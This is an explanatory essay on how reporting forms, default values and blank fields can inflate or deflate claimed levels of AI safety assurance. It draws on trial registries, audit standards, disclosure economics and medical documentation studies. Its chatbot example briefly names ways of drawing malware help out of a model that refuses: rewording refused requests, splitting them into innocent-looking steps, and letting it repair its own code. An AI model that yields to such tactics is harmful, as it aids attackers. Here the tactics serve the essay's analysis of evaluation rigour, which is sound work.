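# How default values and required fields in reporting formats shape claimed levels of AI assurance

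## Reporting forms, fields and levels of assurance

A reporting format, or schema, is the set of fields in a report and the rules for what each field may contain and which are required. Claims that an AI system is safe, tested or low-risk mostly reach readers through formats such as model cards (structured documents describing a model, its uses, its tests and its limitations), evaluation records, incident reports and audit ratings. Whoever designs the form decides which questions a developer must answer, which it may skip, and what the form records if the developer enters nothing. Those choices can make a claim look stronger or weaker than the evidence behind it, even when every entry is true. Researchers have studied this effect mostly outside AI, in clinical trial registries and company accounts, so the argument that it also occurs in AI reporting rests partly on analogy.

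### One test, three forms

Suppose a company wants to know whether its chatbot would help someone write malicious software. One of its engineers types in 50 blunt requests, once each, and every time the chatbot refuses or produces code that does not work. Nobody rewords a refused request, breaks it into innocent-looking steps or lets the model run and repair its own code, though a determined attacker would try all of these. Researchers call the work of drawing out what a model can really do *elicitation*. The company can honestly report that the model passed, but the result covers only people who ask for malware directly.

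Suppose the company reports this on a form with a single field, filled in as "Malware misuse test: passed". A reader learns that someone tested the model and that it met some standard, but can't tell whether the test was the engineer's single pass through the list or a three-month attack by an outside team.

A second field, headed "Limitations (optional)", would give the engineer a place to report the single run and the blunt prompting. If the engineer is busy and skips it, the reader still doesn't learn about either. The reader also can't tell whether the field is blank because the test had no limitations or because the engineer had no time to fill it in.

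A third form requires the engineer to name the tester, the method and the number of runs before submitting it. The entry reads "Passed. Tester: developer's own staff. Method: 50 direct requests, no rewording, no tools. Runs: 1." Anyone can see that this was a quick check. The test is no better than before, and the form does little to prevent lying, because the software would also have accepted "expert attack team, 20 runs" if the engineer had typed that instead.

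### Kinds of field

A field is a slot in a form for one piece of information. ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's public register of medical studies, defines its fields unusually explicitly. Its field list, *Protocol Registration Data Element Definitions for Interventional and Observational Studies*, marks required fields with an asterisk and conditionally required fields with an asterisk in square brackets, and leaves optional fields unmarked.

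A **required field** is one that the rules oblige the reporter to fill in. It is *enforced* only if the system rejects reports that leave it blank. The tester, method and runs fields in the third form are enforced. If the company had only sent a memo telling engineers to record the number of runs, and the software still accepted blanks, the runs field would be required but not enforced.

A **conditional field** becomes required only when another field has a certain answer. On ClinicalTrials.gov, a sponsor who marks a recent study as "Suspended", "Terminated" or "Withdrawn" must briefly explain why it stopped. The company's form could likewise require the firm's name when the reporter answers "tested by an outside firm". As a side effect, some answers require more typing than others.

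An **optional field** may be left empty without breaking any rule, even when the information it would hold is important. For example, the registry's yes/no field for whether a study has a data monitoring committee carries no symbol, so it is optional. This committee is the independent group of scientists who monitor participants' safety and can recommend stopping the study.

A **default value** is the answer the system records, or readers assume, when the reporter does nothing. If the company's form had a "strength of attack" menu initially set to "standard", an engineer who never touched the menu would have claimed a standard attack. A **placeholder** is text that fills a field without giving information, such as "more information needed". A **missing value** is an empty field.

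Software can catch some of these problems with a **validation rule**, an automatic check that an entry is present, of the right type or consistent with other entries. Such a rule would catch an empty runs field or the word "several" where a number belongs, but not a plausible false number. It could also catch a report that names an outside firm as the tester and "developer's own staff" as the method's author.

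### Empty, zero, "no", "unknown", "not tested" and "not applicable"

Suppose the company's form also has a line for working malware obtained by rewording refused requests, but nobody tried to obtain any this way. The engineer could still enter any of six things on that line, each with a different meaning.

| Entry | What the engineer states by it |
|---|---|
| (empty) | Nothing. The engineer may have overlooked the field, lacked the answer or preferred not to give it. |
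| 0 | Someone reworded the requests, counted the results and found no working malware. |
| No | Rewording does not get malware out of this model. This is a verdict on the model, wider than any count. |
| Unknown | The engineer does not have the answer. A colleague might. |
| Not tested | Nobody tried. |
| Not applicable | The question cannot arise, for instance because the system takes no typed requests. |

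Only "not tested" fits the case. "Unknown" is true of the outcome but omits the reason, which the engineer knows. The engineer could even defend a zero as literally true, since no reworded requests were tried and so none produced malware. A count therefore needs its denominator beside it, because 0 out of 50 and 0 out of 0 would both be entered as 0. Even 0 out of 50 does not show that the model never complies. If the 50 blunt requests were a random draw from all such requests, a model that complied with almost 6% of them would still comply with none of the 50 about one time in twenty.

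The meaning of "no" depends on the question. No one reworded the refused requests here, so "no" is a literally correct answer to both "Did anyone reword the refused requests?" and "Did rewording produce malware?" It is an admission in answer to the first question but sounds like reassurance in answer to the second.

Some existing menus keep these answers separate. The ClinicalTrials.gov field for ethics review has different options for approval that the researchers have not yet requested, approval that is pending, and approval that the study does not need. Another field records whether patients outside the trial can get the experimental product. Reporters can answer "Unknown" unless they are both the trial's sponsor and the product's manufacturer.

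Some reporting fields record different situations with the same answer. The ClinicalTrials.gov registry asks whether researchers plan to share participants' anonymised data, and "Undecided" used to be a natural answer for a study at its start. Medical journal editors do not accept that answer, so UCSF's *ClinicalTrials.gov PRS Protocol Registration* (2026), a university's guide to common errors, directs undecided researchers to select "No" and notes that they can change it later. A reader who sees "No" therefore cannot tell whether the researchers have decided against sharing or have not yet decided.

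Banning placeholders has a similar drawback. The registry's *Protocol Registration Quality Control Review Criteria* (2018) prohibits "TBD", "Pending", "N/A" and "None" in free-text fields, which should be left blank when there is nothing to report. This keeps filler out of the record, but a blank can then mean "none", "not yet" or an oversight. "N/A" is still the correct choice in the study phase menu for a trial that involves no drug or biologic product.

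### Limited and reasonable assurance

An assurance level is a stated degree of confidence that a claim about a system or organisation is correct. Auditors mostly use two levels, *reasonable* and *limited*, which differ in how much risk of a wrong conclusion they accept. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISSA 5000 General Requirements for Sustainability Assurance Engagements* (2025) reproduces the formal definitions from the international standard for checking companies' sustainability reports. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner (the person doing the checking) reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level. Limited assurance involves less work and leaves a higher risk, but one still acceptable for the purpose.

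The two conclusions are also worded differently. ICAEW's *Limited assurance vs reasonable assurance*, guidance from the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, gives a model sentence for each. The reasonable assurance conclusion is positive ("in our opinion" the company's statement is reasonably stated), while the limited assurance conclusion is negative ("nothing came to our attention" to indicate that the statement is materially wrong, meaning wrong by enough to matter). Limited assurance involves fewer or different tests, or smaller samples. The threshold for a material error is the same in both, and neither conclusion amounts to certainty.

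The chatbot result could be written in either of these two forms. "Based on 50 direct requests in one run, nothing came to our attention to indicate that the model helps users write malware" is a fair account of what the engineer did. "In our opinion, the model does not help users write malware" would need far more evidence. Strictly, the engineer could offer neither as assurance in the auditors' sense, because the practitioner must be independent of the company and the engineer works there. The word "passed" doesn't show which form is meant, so a reader can take it either way.

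Even the label "limited" covers a wide range of assurance. According to FRAS Canada's *What is the difference between reasonable and limited assurance?*, published by the country's accounting and auditing standards bodies, it runs from just above a level that is clearly more than inconsequential to just below reasonable assurance. The practitioner's report therefore has to summarise the procedures, because readers cannot understand the conclusion without them. The third form in the invented example likewise ties the verdict to an account of the work.

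The IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), written by staff of the international auditing board that wrote the standard, includes omitted information among the possible misstatements, whether the omission was deliberate or accidental. By that reasoning, the engineer's blank limitations field was a misstatement if the missing facts would have changed how a reader understood "passed".

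*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) applies the vocabulary to AI companies and makes "limited assurance" the lowest of four proposed AI Assurance Levels. According to the paper, an audit at that level cannot detect capabilities that require sophisticated elicitation. The engineer's 50 blunt requests did not test for those capabilities.

### Inflation, deflation and completeness

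A claim is *inflated* when its assurance level is higher than the evidence supports, and *deflated* when it is lower. The single box inflates the engineer's result if readers take it for a general finding about malware. Deflation is easier to overlook. Suppose an outside team had attacked the chatbot for three months, and the form's only options were "self-declared" and "certified to a recognised standard". With no recognised standard to certify against, the team would have to tick "self-declared". Its work would then look the same as the engineer's, and a reader might dismiss good evidence.

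To measure inflation or deflation, a researcher has to identify the level claimed in a report and judge what level the underlying test justifies. Many studies of reporting forms instead measure *completeness*, the share of fields that reporters have filled, whether or not the entries are true or useful. Completeness is popular because a program can count filled fields across thousands of records, whereas judging the evidence requires obtaining and reading test logs, protocols or accounts.

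The invented forms show how widely the two measures can differ. The single-box form is 100% complete because the engineer filled its only field. The form with the skipped limitations field is 50% complete, although it gives the reader the same information. Typing "more information needed" under limitations would raise it to 100% without telling the reader anything new. The third form is 100% complete whether it contains the honest entry or the invented attack team. Completeness does measure whether reporters used the space they had, and an empty field contains no caveat, but a high score is compatible with inflation, deflation or neither.

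### Three reporting systems

A study's sponsor or principal investigator fills in its ClinicalTrials.gov record. *ClinicalTrials.gov Background* lists the readers as patients and their families, health professionals, researchers and the public. The US National Library of Medicine runs the site and can turn an entry back at two points, which its staff describe in *Updated Quality Control and Posting Procedures* (2019). Software applies validation rules before submission, and reviewers then check the record for apparent errors and inconsistencies, but do not verify that the science is valid. They raise "major" issues, which the reporter must address, and "advisory" ones, which the reporter may ignore. For trials covered by the 2017 rules, however, the government must post results within 30 days even if the review is unfinished, with a notice that the review is incomplete.

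**XBRL.** Companies that file accounts with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) tag the figures in eXtensible Business Reporting Language (XBRL), a machine-readable format used by investors, analysts and their software. Companies choose tags from a standard list and, under the rules quoted in the SEC's *U.S. GAAP* (2024) review of tagging trends, may create their own only where the list has no appropriate one. According to the SEC's *Staff Interpretations and FAQs Related to Interactive Data Disclosure* (2024), the filing system suspends the whole filing if it finds a tagging error in a main document that carries its tags inside the text, but a warning doesn't stop the filing. Cooley's *SEC to Start Suspending Filings with XBRL Errors in Filing Fee Exhibits*, a law firm's notice, reports that the SEC decided to suspend filings over errors in fee exhibits that had previously drawn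 only warnings.

**Model cards.** On Hugging Face, a website where developers publish AI models, a model card is a text file stored alongside the model. The developer usually writes it, although Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* also recommends input from a project organiser and someone who understands the social effects of technology. Readers range from engineers choosing a model to business analysts. Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation* states that developers can publish a model without a card, and that a card need not contain every section. The specification for the card's machine-readable part, copied in ND-CRANE's *Hugging Face Model Cards*, requires developers who list a test result to supply the score, but the flag that separates results generated by Hugging Face from results the developer reported is optional.

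## What readers infer from an empty field

A developer who publishes a model card without safety results may have run no tests, or may have run them and disliked the results. The reader has to judge how likely each explanation is. Economists studied this problem before model cards existed, using models in which sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. They first concluded that buyers should assume the worst when a seller discloses nothing, and that sellers who expect this will disclose nearly everything. Later theorists found conditions under which sellers still withhold information, and experimenters found that many people are less suspicious of missing information than the theory requires.

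### The unravelling argument

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains the idea with boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds between zero and 100 apples, and they know the seller knows the number. The seller may leave the box unlabelled or print "at least" some number on it, but may not lie. Buyers can conclude that an unlabelled box is empty, because a seller with even three apples could have printed "at least three" and charged more. By the same reasoning, a box marked "at least six" holds exactly six. Buyers assume the fewest apples the label allows, so the seller does best to print the true number.

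The argument also works for test results. Suppose results range from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), with all values equally likely, and at first only developers with results above 0.8 publish them. Blank forms then come from developers between 0 and 0.8, so a careful reader values a blank at their average, 0.4. Developers between 0.4 and 0.8 now lose by staying silent, so they publish too. That lowers the average behind a blank to 0.2, so everyone above 0.2 publishes, and each further round halves the value of a blank. In the end, only a developer with a result of exactly 0 has nothing to gain from publishing.

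Economists call this process *unravelling*. In *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a Stanford slide deck, Smith illustrates the same process with students' grades and proves that it can't stop halfway. Whatever value readers assign to silence, only people with results below that value will stay silent, so their average must be lower than readers estimated.

Milgrom (1981) reached the same conclusion in *Good News and Bad News* using a "persuasion game". A salesman has several pieces of data about a product and may report or conceal each one, but cannot misreport any. The buyer does best by adopting what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", and the salesman responds by disclosing everything that matters to the purchase. In another possible outcome, the buyer ignores all reports, so the salesman reports nothing useful. Milgrom rejects this outcome as unreasonable because a buyer would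 hardly ignore precise, relevant information. It could still occur with a form that readers have got used to ignoring.

### What the argument assumes

Readers must be able to trust or check what reporters disclose. In Grossman's model, sellers make claims that a buyer can verify after the sale, such as the weight of a diamond. A doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world can't be verified, because nobody can say what "best" means. The entry "Malware misuse test: passed" has the same problem. If readers can't tell a meaningful "passed" from a meaningless one, developers with good results can't distinguish themselves by filling in the field.

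Publishing must also cause the developer no loss. Smith shows that when it does, results below some cut-off stay hidden even from fully rational readers. If results are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the cut-off is twice the loss. For example, if publishing causes a loss equivalent to 0.1 on the quality scale, results below 0.2 go unpublished and a careful reader values a blank at 0.1. The loss might come from spending staff time or from helping competitors.

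The argument also holds only if readers know what to ask. Grossman concedes in a footnote that a legal duty to disclose appears useful when a buyer doesn't know which questions matter, as with the many possible defects of a house. *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness* (Li, Peitz and Zhao, 2014) models a monopolist with some customers who don't know that the product might have a harmful effect. The larger the share of unaware customers, the less likely the firm is to disclose. A labelled empty field therefore has an advantage over no field, because someone who has never heard of elicitation won't notice that a report omits it but may wonder about a blank beside "elicitation method".

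Even informed readers may want different things. The economist V. Joseph Hotz and a co-author studied competing products with several attributes and consumers whose tastes differ. They found that in some cases a firm may not disclose its quality, whether high or low, even when disclosure is free. More information can make consumers more willing to switch, which increases price competition and cuts profits.

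Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the salesman's data. The salesman reports the most favourable items that fit, and the buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst item reported. A developer who ran twenty tests but has a form with only three result fields is in the same position as the salesman. A reader who knows about all twenty should treat the other seventeen as no better than the weakest of the three. The size of the form prevents full disclosure even when neither the developer nor the reader makes a mistake.

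Finally, readers must know that the reporter has a result to disclose. Milgrom's buyer can detect any withholding, and so can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Milgrom suggested relaxing this assumption by letting the amount of data vary in a way the buyer can't check, but didn't explore the idea.

### When there may be no result

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information whose release would not affect their firm's future earnings. In the best-known version of his answer, as Smith explains it, some managers have no information and cannot credibly show this, so investors can't distinguish them from managers who are hiding bad news. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, a later article on sellers and buyers, notes that complete scepticism is then inappropriate, since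 a silent seller may have nothing to disclose. Sellers with bad enough news can exploit this by staying silent too. Jung and Kwon developed the model further in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988) and concluded that investors' uncertainty leads to partial disclosure.

A worked example shows how often developers would still leave the field blank. In this example, the quality of a developer's system is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Each developer has a test result with probability *p*, regardless of quality, and the result reveals that quality exactly. Developers with a result of at least *t* publish it, and all others leave the field blank.

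Among all developers, a share 1 − *p* have no result, and their quality averages 1/2. A further share *pt* are withholding a result below *t*, and their quality averages *t*/2. A reader who understands all this values a blank at the weighted average of the two groups:

V = [(1 − p) × 1/2 + pt × t/2] / [(1 − p) + pt]

A developer whose result is exactly *t* must gain nothing by switching between publishing, which readers value at *t*, and silence, which they value at V. If V were above *t*, developers with results just over *t* would start to withhold them. If V were below *t*, those just under it would start to publish. Setting V equal to *t* and multiplying out gives a quadratic equation:

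pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0

The expression under the root in the usual solution is (1 − p)² + p(1 − p), which simplifies to 1 − p. The positive solution is therefore:

t = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p

| Chance that a result exists (p) | Developers withhold results below (t) | Share of all forms left blank | Share of blank forms that hide a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
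| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

When half of developers have results, one with a result of 0.1 can leave the field empty, and readers will rate its system at 0.41. Readers also give 0.41 to the systems of developers who never tested, which average 0.5. An empty field therefore inflates some claims and deflates others, although a careful reader's ratings are right on average. As testing becomes more common, readers rate systems with empty fields lower, and the chance that the developer is withholding a result rises. Some developers still withhold results even when 99% have them, and this ends only when every developer has a result and readers know it.

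### Asking whether a test took place

Suppose the form's designer adds a required field, "Was this tested?", and developers answer it truthfully. Readers can now value the two kinds of blank separately. A developer who answers "no" gets the average for untested systems, 0.5. If a developer answers "yes" but leaves the result blank, readers know that a result exists. Within that group *p* equals 1, so the formula gives a cut-off of 0 and unravelling starts again. Developers who never tested gain because readers no longer suspect them of hiding a result, and at *p* = 0.5 their valuation rises from 0.41 to 0.5.

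The benefit depends on truthful answers, but the temptation to lie is strong. Half of the developers who tested have a result below 0.5, and any of them would get a better valuation by answering "no".

Even a truthful field can discourage testing. On the original form with *p* = 0.5, a developer who has not yet tested can expect an average valuation of 0.59 from testing, because it can publish a good result and hide a bad one, against 0.41 without a test. With the new field, a developer who tests has to reveal the result. The expected valuation is then 0.5, the same as for answering "no", so even a small testing cost makes it better not to test. *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) calls a similar effect paradoxical. In its model, sellers test and disclose unless disclosure is mandatory.

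Less testing isn't always a loss. In *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, Shavell (1994) concludes that voluntary disclosure gives people more incentive to gather information than is good for society, and that mandatory disclosure is desirable for sellers. He distinguishes information that only provides foreknowledge from information that can raise the value of the thing sold. A safety test that allows a developer to fix a flaw raises value, so a designer who adds a "Was this tested?" field for such a flaw may need a separate rule requiring the test.

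A "yes" also doesn't show how demanding the test was. In *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2018) model sellers who choose both which test to take and whether to disclose the result. They conclude that simple pass/fail certificates are likely to dominate the market, and that a planner could make the market more informative by raising the certification standard. A form that asks only whether someone tested the system and whether it passed lets the developer choose an easy test.

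### Readers who take a blank as average

All these calculations assume a reader who thinks about why the field is empty. A naive reader thinks the blank carries no information and assumes average quality, 0.5. Every developer with a result below 0.5 then benefits from withholding it. The withheld results average 0.25, so the naive reader overrates those systems by 0.25 on average.

That error applies to every blank form if all developers have results. If only half do, many blanks come from developers who never tested, whose systems average 0.5. The average behind all blanks is then about 0.42, and the naive reader's estimate is only 0.08 too high. The naive reader's error is therefore largest where nearly everyone tests, which is also where a careful reader would be most suspicious of a blank.

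A minority of naive readers is enough to stop full unravelling. Suppose all developers have results and want the highest average valuation across readers. If one reader in ten values a blank at 0.5 and the rest reason correctly, developers withhold results below about 0.09. If half the readers are naive, the cut-off rises to 0.33.

### Experiments on silence

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the theory in a laboratory game. A sender held private information and chose whether to give it to a receiver, who then acted on the information or on the sender's silence. The experimenters also asked players what they believed, which helps to distinguish senders who misjudge receivers from receivers who are naive.

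Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders had left out, and senders seem to have understood this and responded sensibly to it.

Jin and colleagues limit their finding about receivers to play without repeated feedback. This matters for the theory because Grossman's buyers need no experience to draw the right conclusion, only the seller's motives. Many people in the experiment apparently couldn't do that without feedback. Readers of real forms are probably in a similar position, since someone who downloads a model with an empty limitations field may never find out what the developer could have written there.

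In a second experiment, *Complex Disclosure*, the same researchers removed the option of silence. Senders had to report their information truthfully but could choose how complicated to make the report. They chose complex reports more than half the time, and this benefited them because receivers made systematic mistakes in reading these reports. The published article suggests that receivers may be naive about why senders use complexity, overconfident in reading complex reports, or both. In an earlier version, Jin, Luca and Martin blamed overconfidence alone and stated that receivers understood that senders were using complexity to hide bad news. If the earlier explanation is right, suspicion does not protect readers who overestimate their ability to work out the answer. A truthful entry in a required field can therefore still mislead readers, for example if it is a long table of scores from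 which few could work out the failure rate.

The way a form shows a missing answer may affect what readers infer from it. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* adapts the original game so that receivers see which of several attributes the sender disclosed. Its hypothesis is that seeing a pattern of revealed and hidden attributes helps receivers think through what a hidden one might contain. It draws on earlier studies in which people reasoned better about multiple possibilities when the presentation directed their attention to each one. A column about the original experiment on the economics website VoxEU recommends that officials help customers "to understand the sound of silence". On a form, that might mean printing "developer gave no answer" instead of leaving the field blank.

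### Evidence from companies

Outside the laboratory, researchers rarely know what a silent reporter was hiding. Smith's lecture reviews several studies of company disclosure that partly avoid this problem, because investors know that managers have the information. For example, companies often redact details from contracts that they must file with the SEC, and Gow, Larcker and Zakolyukina found that managers on conference calls sometimes refuse to answer questions about amounts, locations and times. Smith thinks the cost of disclosure explains such cases better than Dye's model does, and that Dye's model better fits drug and biotechnology companies, whose trials produce verifiable results at times that outsiders can't predict.

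Managers also volunteer bad-news forecasts more often than voluntary disclosure models can explain, according to Smith's account of work by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma. Managers may want a reputation for candour, or may fear lawsuits if they delay. AI developers might have similar motives. If so, readers who assume the worst about every blank field would judge them too harshly.

### From games to real forms

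A reporter may leave a field on a real form blank because they skipped it, as the busy engineer did, whereas the sender in the laboratory game has chosen to be silent. Dye's model can accommodate this because, as Smith notes, its uninformed managers could equally be managers who have information but do not care about the price. If every developer has a result but one in ten skips optional fields whatever the result is, this is the case of *p* = 0.9, and readers cannot tell developers who leave the field blank to conceal results below 0.24 from those who skipped it carelessly. A required field prevents this if the software rejects blanks and the menu offers no vague answer in their place.

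The models also reduce a report to one number that everyone wants to be high. Polinsky and Shavell, in *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, point out that consumers use risk information to decide how to use a product as well as whether to buy it. A hospital that has already chosen a model still needs to know which patients the developer left out of the tests, and it can't learn that by assuming the worst about a blank field.

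Forms should not necessarily require everything. Grossman warns that broad disclosure duties, such as the securities-law duty to reveal all material facts, can lead sellers who fear lawsuits to disclose enormous amounts of partly irrelevant information. Buyers then have to pay to interpret it, and the disclosures may become too noisy to reveal quality. He concludes that buyers are better off without such a law when disclosing the material facts costs nothing, but urges extreme caution about extending that conclusion to cases where disclosure is costly.

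Many AI reports also pass through software before anyone reads them. If a program turns the entries into a score, the way it treats blanks can determine how they are interpreted before a reader has a chance to be sceptical.

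## How pre-filled answers change what is claimed

Programs that turn forms into scores often replace blanks with a default value. People who fill in forms by hand also encounter defaults, such as menus already set to an answer or sentences already written. The finished report can then contain a claim that nobody decided to make. A wrong default makes the claim too strong if it is reassuring and too weak if it is cautious.

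### Three kinds of default

A *pre-entered answer* is already on the form when the reporter opens it. For example, the chatbot company's "strength of attack" menu starts at "standard". The engineer can see and change this answer, but after submission a reader can't tell whether the engineer chose "standard" or never touched the menu.

An *assumed value* is one the software supplies when a field is empty, as happens with some XBRL data. It doesn't appear on the form, and the reporter may never learn what it was. The stored record still contains a blank, so anyone who can open the record can undo the assumption, but a reader who sees only the resulting score can't.

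*Template text* is ready-made wording that the reporter inserts or inherits. Some of it makes no claim, like the "more information needed" in many model cards. Other template text makes substantive claims, sometimes many at once. For example, a doctor who adds "all other systems negative" to a patient's notes claims to have asked about every body system the notes don't mention.

The harm a default does depends on which answer is pre-filled and which answer is usually true. Suppose 100 developers must report whether a skilled team tried to elicit dangerous behaviour from their model, and only 20 had such a team. Suppose also that a quarter of developers whose pre-filled answer is wrong fail to correct it. If the default is "yes", 20 of the 80 developers without a team leave it, so 40 developers claim to have had one and half of those claims are false. If the default is "no", 5 of the 20 developers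 with a team leave it, so only 15 developers claim to have had one, all truthfully, and 5 of the 85 "no" answers are wrong.

The cautious default of "no" does better here because most developers had no team. If 80 of the 100 had a team, that default would produce 40 "no" answers, and half of them would be wrong.

### Why reporters leave a default in place

The simplest explanation for why people keep pre-filled answers is that checking and changing them takes time. Another is that people read a default as a recommendation. An engineer may assume that whoever set the menu to "standard" knew what most tests look like. The explanation that matters most for honesty is that leaving a false answer may feel less like lying than writing one. An engineer who would never type "expert attack team" might leave those words if they were already there.

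These explanations lead to different predictions, so an experimenter could separate them by changing the form.

| Change to the form | If effort is the cause | If implied recommendation is the cause | If a false answer is easier to leave than to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the default takes as long as changing it | The effect disappears | The effect remains | The effect remains |
| Reporters learn that a computer chose the default at random | The effect remains | The effect disappears | The effect remains |
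| The false default harms the reporter instead of helping | The effect remains | The effect remains | The effect disappears |

A pre-filled tax return would suit the last of these tests. The tax authority might enter too little income for some people and too much for others. If effort were the only cause, both groups would leave the error uncorrected equally often. Temptation would be part of the explanation if people whose income was understated left it much more often. In practice there is probably more than one cause, in which case each effect would be smaller but still present.

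Research on time pressure offers some support for the effort explanation. In *The Limits of Defaults*, White and colleagues (2021) studied "action defaults", which count a person who does nothing as agreeing to the behaviour the designer wants, such as donating. They ran four experiments, one of them preregistered with a nationally representative sample, and pooled the results with those of four pilot experiments. They found that action defaults had a larger advantage when people had little time to decide, and a trivial advantage or none when people had longer.

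That pattern would explain why a busy engineer leaves the menu unchanged, but it doesn't rule out other causes. White and colleagues expected the result because people in a hurry may rely more on cues in their surroundings, such as a default that looks like advice. Whatever the cause, a default on a form completed in the last ten minutes before a product launch will probably have more influence than the same default on a form an auditor works through over a week.

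There is also evidence that people look for a motive behind a default. Krijnen and colleagues (2018) describe a temporary jump in refusals to donate organs after the Dutch legislature proposed changing its donation policy. Some of the people who refused were registering for the first time, but others withdrew their earlier consent. Krijnen and colleagues think it likely that some residents read an intention into the change. A wish to avoid effort would not explain the withdrawals, because withdrawing took more effort than doing nothing.

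Designers can't avoid the problem by using required fields, because some people who would have left a blank will enter "no". The same article reports that refusals to donate organs rose markedly after Virginia and Texas stopped relying on explicit consent in the early 1990s and instead made residents state a preference when they applied for or renewed a driving licence.

Organ donation differs from safety reporting because a person's wish to donate has no correct answer to look up, so a default can change the wish without making anyone's statement false. Whether a team attacked a chatbot, however, is a matter of fact. Unlike a person with no strong preference about donation, someone who knows that fact has a reason to correct a wrong default, but they may also have a reason to keep it.

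### How large the effect is

*When and why defaults influence decisions*, a meta-analysis by Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), pooled the results of 58 studies with 73,675 participants. The average effect of a default was 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). A summary from Columbia Business School, where several of the researchers worked, gives a range of 0.63 to 0.68 and translates it into a difference of about 27 percent in how often people choose an option when it is preselected. The usual conversion from standard deviations gives the same figure in percentage points if opinion is evenly divided. In that case, an option that 37% of people would choose when the alternative is the default would be chosen by about 63% if it were the default.

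The effect was large on average but varied widely between studies. White and colleagues note that the meta-analysis had an I² of 98%, which means that sampling chance explains almost none of the variation in the studies' results. Many of the pooled studies found that the default had no effect or backfired.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much the effect varies between studies. The confidence interval extends 0.15 on either side of the average, which implies a standard error of about 0.077. Multiplying that by the square root of 58 gives a standard deviation of about 0.58. If the true effects follow a bell curve, the average of 0.68 is 1.17 standard deviations above zero, and defaults would have a negative effect in about one new setting in eight. The average could also be too high if researchers were less likely to publish studies in which defaults failed.

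The 27% is a poor forecast for any particular form because the studies covered many topics and countries, and a developer reporting a safety test has more at stake than someone choosing between two options in a survey. The meta-analysis does show that a preselected answer often changes the outcome by enough to matter. A designer who wants to know how many reporters will leave a menu untouched has to test that menu, for instance by giving half the reporters a version with no answer selected.

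### What doctors wrote and what they did

To find out whether template text inflates claims, researchers have to watch the work as well as read the record. Berdahl, Moran and colleagues did this in two American emergency departments (*Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior*, 2019). Observers followed licensed doctors training in emergency medicine, and audio recorders captured what the doctors asked their patients. To keep the doctors from changing their habits, the researchers told them the study was about how they used their time. Three of the twelve participants withdrew after learning the real purpose, which left nine doctors and 180 patient visits.

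The researchers compared two sections of the notes with what happened. The *review of systems* is a list of questions about symptoms in up to 14 parts or functions of the body, such as the heart or digestion. The *physical examination* lists what the doctor checked by looking, touching or listening. Berdahl and colleagues say both sections are prone to error because doctors so widely use text that the software enters for them.

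In the typical visit, the notes listed all 14 systems as reviewed, but the recording supported only five. Across all visits, the recordings confirmed 755 of 1,961 systems (38.5%). The notes on physical examinations were more accurate, but observers still confirmed only 760 of the 1,429 systems (53.2%) for which the notes described something an observer could have seen. Another 272 entries described nothing observable. An observer can check "lungs clear to auscultation", because the doctor must have used a stethoscope, but not "respirations unlabored".

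In 97 of the 177 visits with a usable review of systems, doctors wrote that all other systems were negative, or something equivalent. The researchers counted this statement as a claim to have covered all 14 systems. When they ignored it and counted only the systems that doctors had listed individually, the recordings confirmed 707 of 1,304, or 54.2%. Subtracting these figures from the totals with the statement included shows that it added 657 claimed systems, of which the recordings confirmed 48, or about 7%.

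Doctors who used the statement claimed to have reviewed 14 systems but had discussed a median of five with the patient. That was close to the median of four for doctors who listed every system individually. Listing systems individually did not ensure accuracy either, since nearly half of those entries had no support in the recordings.

Doctors mostly did the examinations that mattered for the complaint, and the unsupported entries were mostly for other parts of the body. Among patients with abdominal, urinary or genital complaints, only 3 of 55 recorded examinations of that region lacked support from the observers, compared with 27 of 33 recorded examinations of the ears, nose and throat. For patients with chest pain or shortness of breath, 4 of 38 heart and lung examinations were unsupported, compared with 22 of 26 for the ears, nose and throat. A colleague reading the notes might guess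 this pattern, but a program that counts examined systems would give every entry the same weight.

These figures don't show that templates caused the inflation. Berdahl and colleagues say they could not properly investigate the influence of templates, menus or copied text, and they had no comparison group working without them. American doctors also had a financial motive, because the government's health insurance programmes began tying payment to documentation in 1995. The researchers recommend that payers remove the rewards for long notes. To separate the two causes, a hospital could give some doctors blank notes and others templates while paying for both the same way.

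Some of the mismatches may also be the observers' errors. Ten of the twelve observers were undergraduates, who could have missed a subtle check, and doctors sometimes saw patients when no observer was present. But when a symptom could belong to more than one system, the researchers favoured the doctors by assigning it to maximise the number of systems discussed and minimise the number claimed. Nine doctors from one training programme are a small sample, but all of them behaved similarly at both hospitals. Accuracy was about the same at both, although nearly every doctor had a scribe to help with the notes at one hospital and none did at the other.

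*Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* (2024) suggests that the problem extends beyond emergency medicine. It compared video recordings of 49 visits to US veterans' clinics with the notes that 11 clinicians wrote. Nearly half of the notes referred to information or observations that reviewers could not verify, and the notes left out most of the issues that patients raised themselves. They still scored above 4 out of 5 on every quality measure except thoroughness, so reviewers can evidently rate a note highly even when it contains claims that they cannot verify.

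### Scoring a blank as the worst case

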